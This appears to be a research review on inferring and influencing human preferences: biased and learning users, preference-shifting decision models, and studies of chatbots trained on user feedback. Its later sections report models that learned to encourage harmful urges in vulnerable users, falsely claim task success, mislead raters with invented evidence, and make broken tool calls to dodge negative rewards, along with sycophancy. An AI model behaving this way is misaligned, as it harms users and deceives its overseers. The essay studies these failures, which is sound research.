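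Suppose a user tries several study methods, always recognises success, and mistakes half of all failures for successes. A method that works 40% of the time will seem to work 70% of the time, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The user will therefore behave exactly like an unbiased user whose method does work 70% of the time, and an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two apart, however long the observer watches. In simulations, several statistical methods all did no better than chance at identifying the biased users from up to 800 choices, but an observer who also saw the true results soon told the users apart.

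Confirmation bias is different because the chance of misreading a failure rises with the user's confidence. This can trap a user permanently on an inferior option. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds, because many had settled on such an option. But an observer can also detect the bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it.

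Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two kinds of user at any chosen error rate. The guarantee applies if the bias is strong enough, given the user's confidence, that the user would probably misread every failure in the run. At a 10% error rate, the formula required up to 260 forced failures in their main example, but 16 were enough in simulation when the observer also made users stick with the option. When users could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

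The same test can fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on confidence. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to forced failures just as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether patient observation alone could detect confirmation bias, and which interventions would detect a fixed tendency to mistake failures for successes.

The researchers don't recommend using the test as it stands. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away, and the researchers say that fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. They would allow tests only with consent, in low-stakes settings and with counter-evidence that the user can check. They also haven't tested the method on people. A deeper limit follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Someone who sticks with a failing study method may be misreading the results, but they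 may also enjoy the method or be right to expect better results. The experiment distinguishes the two kinds of user in the model, but the designer has to assume that real users are one of those two kinds.

### People who are still learning what they like

Most IRL assumes that the person already knows what they want and how to get it. But someone choosing films may still be finding out which ones they enjoy, so their early choices are poor evidence of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a machine can infer by watching such a person, and finds that the answer depends on how the person learns.

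The first assumption is only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. A machine can then find the person's favourite option simply by treating their latest choice as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss under this rule is at most one point more than the upper limit on the person's own loss while learning.

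The machine may never learn how much the person likes the options they don't choose. Someone who orders tea every day may dislike coffee or like it exactly as much. Neither person has any regret, so a machine that watches them can't determine whether to offer coffee when the tea runs out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any inference method, there is some no-regret learner for which the method's average error about the rewards doesn't shrink.

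The prospects are better if the person keeps making Boltzmann-type mistakes while their estimates of the options improve. The machine can then count choices. For two options,

r(A) − r(B) ≈ (1/β)·log(N_A/N_B),

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the person has picked each one. If someone has picked A 730 times and B 270 times, A is better by about 1 point if β = 1, or by 0.2 points if β = 5. The count includes early choices, when the person knew less, but their effect fades. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the machine's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error shrinks towards zero. A version of the guarantee also covers tasks with many situations, giving more weight to those the person visits often.

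The machine needs to know β, and the guarantee begins only after the person has tried every option. The guarantee is also weak for options that people rarely choose. With β = 2, someone picks an option that is 3 points worse only about once in 400 choices. The machine can therefore learn how a person ranks the options they usually reject only from their mistakes, and it gets no more of this information once they stop making them.

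A person's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences while they are still learning than after it has settled. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their presses don't reveal which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning might press the first button, get an apple and press it again. The second press suggests that they like apples, since a person who preferred bananas would be more likely to switch. If one button reliably produced apples and the other bananas, the presses of the person who knew this would usually reveal more.

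The pattern was similar on a simulated grid with one hole, two rewarding squares and 25 possible sets of preferences. Over repeated attempts, learners revealed more about their preferences than experienced but error-prone people when both had β = 2, and less when both had β = 10. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which covers any learner without long-run regret. Giles and Chan's algorithm was given the person's learning rule, so it could interpret each change in behaviour.

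Some stable biases are informative for a similar reason. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole no matter which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is.

These benefits disappear if the machine has the wrong model of the person. When Giles and Chan's algorithm treated a learner as someone with a fixed policy, it assigned the true preferences barely more than the 4% probability it would have assigned by guessing, even after 181 attempts. An algorithm that allowed for learning usually did well, even when some details of its learning rule were wrong. If designers can't model the learning, they can let people practise before recording them, as many IRL studies do.

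Practice doesn't help if the machine controls what people can try. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, the machine only observes, and the person is free to try everything. A film recommender, by contrast, decides much of what its users try. If it never shows someone a documentary, they may never find out whether they like documentaries, and the recommender can't infer it from their viewing record.

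## When the machine changes the preferences themselves

A film recommender may change what people enjoy by deciding what they watch. Most of the methods so far, including uninfluenceable learning, treat θ as a fixed fact for the machine to discover. If θ can change, even a machine that knew everything about a person would need a rule for choosing between their old preferences and their new ones.

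A short conversation with a chatbot can briefly change what people say matters to them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Compared with the readers, those who chatted gave more weight to personal aims, such as getting ahead, relative to values that concern other people. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

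### A decision process with several rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover changes like these. In a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), θ can take several values, each with its own reward function. The transition rule covers changes in both θ and the state, and both can depend on the machine's action. Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because the rewards that existing methods learn from people reflect their beliefs, moods and biases at the time, as well as their tastes.

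In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob's opinion of the two actions depends on which Bob is asking:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

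These opinions also cover situations Bob isn't in. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to like them, while the other Bob wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

A designer could add θ to the state of an ordinary MDP, as with habits and beliefs, but the planner would still need a single reward for each step. The obvious choice is to base it on the opinion Bob holds at that step. Over T steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time then earns −100 + 100(T − 1), and doing nothing earns 10T. The totals are 0 and 20 for two steps, and 100 and 30 for three. When T is three or more, the best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

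A stronger objection from the original Bob only delays the point at which influencing him gives a higher total. If the first exposure subtracted 10,000 points instead of 100, that point would come at 113 steps.

Accepting this result because Bob will be more satisfied assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which a designer has no clear way to check. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which both of the person's selves would rather the machine did nothing, but it influences the person anyway. The first self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and the second gives them 25 and 20. Because the second self gives higher scores to both, over ten steps the machine can earn 185 points by creating that self and preserving it until the last step, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

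To say that a machine has influenced someone, one needs to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy for this comparison. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction),

and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. The definition includes side effects as well as changes that help the machine to score.

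### Eight ways to choose whose opinion counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and use two more examples to distinguish them. The first, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about Derek, who has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he will dislike living as a poet once he does. The second is about a news reader who enjoys clickbait at first and then becomes disillusioned, after which the recommendations earn less.

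In the table, R(θ) is the reward that cognitive state θ assigns to the machine's action, Σ sums the rewards over all steps, and θ₀ and θ_T are the person's first and last cognitive states. Bob starts with his original views.

| Objective | What the machine maximises | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ) | Influences him | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
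| Final reward | Σ R(θ_T) | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given inaction)·R(θ) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ), if θ changes just as under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
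| Myopic reward | R(θₜ) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait, until disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*) for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Σ R(θ) no lower than under inaction for any θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Real-time reward appeals to the idea that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Bob's case shows the drawback of this objective.

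Final reward relies on hindsight instead, since people often understand their own lives better afterwards. But it ignores what they thought beforehand, so influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing even if there is only one step. Once converted, Bob gives his conversion 100 points, whereas the original Bob would have given inaction 10. For Derek, the best policy encourages him to write until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so that he longs to be a poet again when he judges the outcome.

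Even when a machine's actions are judged only by the person's initial preferences, the best way to satisfy those preferences may involve changing them. By Derek's initial standards, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him writing. He then rates his life at −10 a step, but the machine carries on because only his initial preferences count. The change in his preferences earns no reward in itself, but it results from the policy that best satisfies his initial ones.

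Initial preferences can also lock a person in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, the system's best policy is to keep him that way and to convert him again if he somehow recovers. Relearning his preferences every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because if Bob has never had the chance to change, he will still want the same things.

Carroll and colleagues show how both problems could arise in the cooking game Overcooked. Suppose the person enjoys some kitchen jobs more than others and comes to like whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves fetching onions can get up to 3 points of enjoyment from each soup, while someone who loves serving can get only 1. With real-time reward, a robot may block the plates until a person who likes serving gives up and learns to like fetching onions. With initial reward,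 it may block the onions so that the same person never picks one up, even when doing so would help the team.

Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the machine. But Derek would have remained ambitious, so the machine still makes him a poet. The objective also doesn't allow a machine to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids any departure from the preference changes that would have happened anyway. This rules out manipulation, but also much of what tutors and therapists do. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

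Privileged reward uses a single θ* that the designer considers correct, such as what the person would want with full information and a calm mind. The objective is good if θ* is well chosen, but choosing it is difficult. Even once θ* is chosen, the machine may move the person away from it, as it does when θ* is Derek's ambition.

ParetoUD lets the machine influence people but requires its policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning at least as good as inaction according to every θ. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the machine picks a Pareto efficient one, so that no other is better according to one θ without being worse according to another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, and so does the present Taylor. The machine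 may then encourage either one.

### Why the length of the horizon doesn't settle it

Since Bob is safe for the first two steps, a designer might keep the machine's horizon short, so that it counts only rewards in the near future. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues gives some support to this idea. It concerns DR-MDPs with finitely many situations, no randomness, and two values of θ, where the machine can change the first into the second but not back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run. If

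r̄(after influence, scored by the new θ) − r̄(best without influence, scored by the old θ) > ε

for some positive ε, then every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person once the horizon is long enough. The proof rests on the same arithmetic as Bob's example. Bringing about the change costs a fixed amount, while the gain recurs at every step, so sooner or later it outweighs any finite objection.

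A short horizon can also prevent some kinds of influence, because a machine that plans only five steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten. But *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises short horizons, arguing that ratings of immediate satisfaction favour instant gratification over people's long-term welfare.

The clickbait example supports this. A recommender with a one-step horizon offers clickbait because the reader's disappointment comes later and isn't counted. With a longer horizon, it offers news because it accounts for the later loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make viewers addicted, which takes more than one video.

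There may be no horizon long enough or short enough to remove every kind of influence. In one constructed example, the machine needs two steps to influence the person, and the benefit then shrinks by a point each step. Influence is worthwhile only with a horizon of 6 to 15 steps. A horizon that removes one kind of influence may therefore encourage another.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last. The site seems short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time, but each prediction depends on which videos it will recommend next, and it retrains on sessions from its latest policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that, with accurate predictions and a stable environment, this process converges on the policy that maximises time over the whole session. Retraining gradually takes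 the viewer's reaction into account because that reaction affects how long the session lasts, whereas in the help example it left out the patient's reaction.

### Which influence is legitimate

Most people will feel that the machine should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, Diana gives a nudge −100 points and inaction 10. Once she has exercised, she gives a nudge 100 and inaction −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two DR-MDPs have the same structure. If the trainer should nudge Diana but nobody should convert Bob, then no general formula over rewards and transitions can give both answers.

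One reply is that the rewards are missing information, and that the difference between Bob and Diana might appear in them if a designer asked both people enough questions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice, and think existing methods could well learn similar rewards for both. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests what the missing information might be by distinguishing between satisfying a preference induced by a machine and the flourishing that comes with a commitment that is informed, open to revision and endorsed on reflection. A DR-MDP contains no record of how a preference came about, so a designer would have to add one.

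ParetoUD is meant to avoid the question by accepting only influence that every self approves of. It generalises a test for nudges by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it. (Paul and Sunstein had asked only for approval afterwards, which a manipulated person might give.) This makes ParetoUD extremely cautious, because it rejects a policy if even one self objects, and it counts the selves at every θ the person could reach under any policy. A system that offered Bob a reliable news digest would need the consent of the conspiracy theorist he might have become, even if it never showed him a conspiracy theory. In the examples of Bob and Diana, the only policy ParetoUD accepts is inaction.

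Several of the objectives also depend on what counts as inaction, which is often unclear. A news feed has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice in the clickbait example, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The chatbot experiment has a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues compared conversations with reading AI-written text, so the reported difference leaves out any influence the text itself had. How a person would develop without the machine is also not always a good standard, for example if they are addicted to something. Carroll and colleagues argue that the concept of inaction is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be especially careful where they can't say what inaction would be.

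They conclude that designers must choose between doing very little and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change.

### Limits on how a machine may change people

The rewards in a DR-MDP score the machine's actions and can't directly represent a person's preference about moving from one θ to another. Someone may like sweet food, for instance, and also want to like it less. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) centres on such preferences about preferences. In its proposal, the machine estimates the person's long-term well-being and tries to improve it, but only with policies that satisfy limits on how the person may change. The model separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, which it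 divides into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.

The proposal has five of these limits, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence caps the conflict between the layers, added up over time. A machine shouldn't feed a short-term want in a way that keeps undermining a deeper commitment.
- Reflective endorsement caps the dissatisfaction that the person would feel at the end, looking back on the whole course of events.
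- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences may move away from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the machine to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Bounded influence has the most explicit formula:

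Σ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | baseline]) ≤ B,

where E is an average over everything that might happen, d is a measure of distance and B is the total budget. A second limit applies to the distance at each step. Designers could also build such a limit into training as a penalty.

These limits allow much more than ParetoUD does. A machine may change someone's mind even if one of their possible selves objects, provided that the change is gradual, honest and welcome in retrospect. The separate record of beliefs could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since conspiracy theories would make Bob's factual beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise would leave Diana's as accurate as before.

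Some of the limits have gaps on their own. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob would endorse his conversion, so the other limits have to make up for it. Derek's assistant could also pass the endorsement test if it stopped encouraging him just before the end. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer period, which would make this harder.

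The formula for bounded influence also misses some changes, because it compares averages. Suppose that θ is a position on a political scale and that a recommender pushes each moderate user to one extreme or the other at random. The average stays in the middle, so the recommender satisfies the formula however small the budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, because it compares the whole distribution of changes.

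The proposal also doesn't remove the need to judge which influence is legitimate. Kanwal and Tran chose the five limits themselves and describe them as one possible set. Somebody still has to pick the baseline, which for an educational program might be a human tutor instead of no teaching, and decide how much change is too much. A person trying to give up smoking, for example, may want a larger and faster change than the default allows. The advantage over an ordinary reward function is that these decisions are explicit, so people can argue about them.

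Nobody has yet tested Constructive Alignment, and it is not yet a complete algorithm that could be tested. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers of preference, the conflict between them and the errors in people's beliefs, and where to set the limits.

A later simulation takes up the idea of guiding how preferences change, but not the five limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant slowly updates its picture of its user's values, and at the same time pulls the user towards that picture. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and people do better if their values keep up. In the model's equations, if circumstances change at a steady rate and all users are alike, the assistant multiplies the distance by which users lag behind by

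1 + α/λ,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is the speed at which it updates its picture. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, users trail five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt how strongly they hold to their picture of the user, to avoid locking people into outdated values.

This conclusion depends on assistants pulling people towards their own past. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, users of all three chatbots moved in much the same direction, towards personal aims. But ten minutes gives a chatbot little time to learn about a user, so assistants that have learned about their users over years might have a different effect.

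## What happens when language models are trained on feedback they can influence

Companies that run chatbots already train them on how users react. A heart under a message, a thumbs-down or a decision to keep chatting can all feed into the reward, and the model can affect each through what it writes. In several studies, this kind of training raised ratings while answers got no better or got worse. But higher ratings alone don't show that a model has changed anyone's judgement.

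### Three ways for ratings to rise

Suppose a chatbot learns to praise every business plan, and its average score goes up. One possibility is that the reward model overestimates how highly users would rate praise. Another is that users have always rated praise highly, even when the plan is bad, and the chatbot has exploited this fixed flaw in their judgement. Or months of praise may have changed the users, so that they now find ordinary criticism rude and mark it down.

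The response function H, which here covers how people rate answers, depends on the policy if a person would rate the same answer differently after using a different chatbot. Each round of training then starts with people who rate answers differently than before. If the rating would be the same, H doesn't depend on the policy, and training has only moved the chatbot toward answers that already scored well.

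### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Another copy of the same model played most of the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations served as examples to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. The chatbot learned something harmful in all four settings:

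| Setting | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with extreme views |

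These habits appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same training.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to 2%. The chatbot could read background notes about each user, and it learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% while behaving properly with everyone else. It still targeted the 2% when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

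The safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about its success and steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) often showed no change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores on these tests matched the original's.

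The model that played the users followed the same instructions from the first round to the last, so training can't have changed how it judged. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", and think "feedback tampering" fits deeper and more lasting changes in a person. As in Taylor's two-model example, a favourable answer counts however the machine obtained it. In three of the settings, the chatbot exploited a fixed flaw, such as the user's inability to see that a booking had failed. The setting with risky choices comes closest to a shift in judgement, because the chatbot changed what the user did and the outcome affected later ratings. But the researchers had decided in advance that the risk would turn out well.

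The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, although the 2% result suggests that a small minority could be enough. It also provides little evidence about slow manipulation. When Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, it became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two steps.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

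In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge small language models before and after RLHF. For one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. For the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

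| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests people tried. The raters put in at least as much effort as before. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, so they had little opportunity to adapt to the new one. The change was in the answers, which exploited weaknesses the raters already had.

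As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people much less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not cause the effect.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also co-led the study with simulated users, later found serious problems in the code. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, explains that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The answering model saw so little of the passage that, by GPT-4o's estimate, it lacked the information it needed for 86–88% of the questions. It could still learn to be persuasive even though it had little chance of answering correctly.

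Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the original short passages but made the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is realistic, since people don't have time to check everything either.

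The critics didn't repeat the study with people, and they tested only one of the two reading set-ups. For programming, they showed only that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original percentages are still evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards a model for sounding convincing, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a reward model that can check the passage also rewards correct answers. In the reading task, the main flaw was in the reward model, and raters in a hurry had the same flaw.

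### Training on live reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained chatbots on signals from real users. They built a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, as users do for about one message in a thousand. They combined its score with the usual scores for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to chatbots trained with different weights on the heart score. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

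| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

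The goodbyes seem to result from a flaw in the reward model, which scored a sign of a good conversation as if it were a cause of one. But real users also gave more hearts, especially in role play, relationship advice and companionship, and the chatbot's tone had become warmer, so some of the gain probably came from something people do reward. The test couldn't show how much, or whether the warmer tone was good for users.

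Some indirect evidence suggests that users' standards didn't change much. For ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. If each version had quickly changed what its users asked or liked, a fixed reward model scoring fixed prompts would probably have predicted the change in hearts poorly.

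*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. Version 12 exploited its reward model, which rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. Users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. If version 12 had changed users' tastes in its favour, their engagement should have risen.

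Nie and colleagues also found that reward models went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 61% of the time in that month's live chats with annotators, but only 50–51% of the time in the next three batches. This was probably because the new chatbots produced kinds of conversation that the old reward model had never seen, rather than because the annotators' preferences had changed. The annotators worked to stable guidelines, and a reward model trained on all the data up to December did well on both the oldest batch (64%) and the newest (67%), which would be difficult if they had reversed their judgements.

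In March 2026, Cursor reported the results of retraining its coding assistant on live user responses to its work. The assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor was releasing a new version every five hours and had caught the assistant making broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. The assistant had also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, whereas Meta's chatbots had learned to ask fewer questions. In both cases, the behaviour the company counted didn't always match a useful reply, and the model exploited the difference.

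### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

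The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the model in a randomised comparison. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

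The best explanation for this is that users have a fixed tendency to reward agreement, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A flaw in the reward model can't fully explain it, because the users in the comparison liked the new version too. A shift in users' standards also seems unlikely to be the main cause, since they had so little time with the update. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no figures for the separate effects, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not be the only cause.

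OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when users rated the model well, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, a 2026 study of 106 language models, refers to a later reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

### Sycophancy in current models

These changes haven't eliminated sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that a model without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a standard benchmark. Telling it to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8%. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged people's actions independently and when replying to those people. The models withheld between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama)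 of their criticisms from the user. Most withheld more when the user expressed emotion.

These studies measure how models behave but don't show that feedback training caused the behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes one way it could. According to the summary in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and training then produces more agreement.

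RLHF usually maximises the reward minus λ times a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model agrees with users half the time, and agreement adds one point to the reward. The best policy then agrees 73% of the time if λ = 1, and 88% of the time if λ = 0.5. The result is the same whether the extra point reflects what raters like or an error in the reward model.

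*Via Negativa* argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because people who compare two answers can't fully separate how good an answer is from how much it agrees with them. This may be true when comparisons are the only reward signal, but OpenAI's account suggests that other signals can limit the effect.

Some sycophancy may not come from feedback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models continued to rely on information in the conversation when they were no longer acting directly as the user's assistant. The models may partly be treating the user's claim as evidence and giving it too much weight. A habit can also grow during training without the feedback rewarding it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis in the chatbot's replies rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training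 steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages.

### Whether assistants change how people judge

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and certain in their views, and more likely to consider themselves intelligent and empathetic. The participants also rated the agreeable answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. According to research summarised in *SWAY* (2026), people can become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

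The effects may also build up with use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. By contrast, the effect of the single short chat in Rahman and colleagues' experiment soon faded.

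The trial supports part of the third explanation, since people responded to the kind of chatbot they used. But the researchers chose how each chatbot behaved. Showing that training exploits this response would also require evidence that the changed users rate answers differently and that the model learns to cause this change.

If that happened, retraining could make a small bias much larger. Suppose each round of training makes a chatbot agree with its users as often as they reward agreement. Users who are used to a chatbot that never agrees reward agreement 30% of the time, and this rate rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of agreement they get used to. The chatbot would settle at 30% if its users never adapted, but if they adapt after each round, its rate of agreement rises from 30% to 45% to 52.5% and approaches 60%.

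### A design that could tell the explanations apart

A researcher could ask different judges to score the chatbot's answers to the same prompts from before and after training, without telling them which came first. For each explanation, the table shows how the newer answers would compare with the older ones if that explanation alone were true and the newer answers were actually no better. In the last column, the reward model has learned from people who already use the newer chatbot.

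| Who scores the answers | Flaw in the reward model | Fixed flaw in judgement | Shifted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| New raters with little time | No higher | Higher | No higher |
| Experts with plenty of time and all the evidence | No higher | No higher | No higher |
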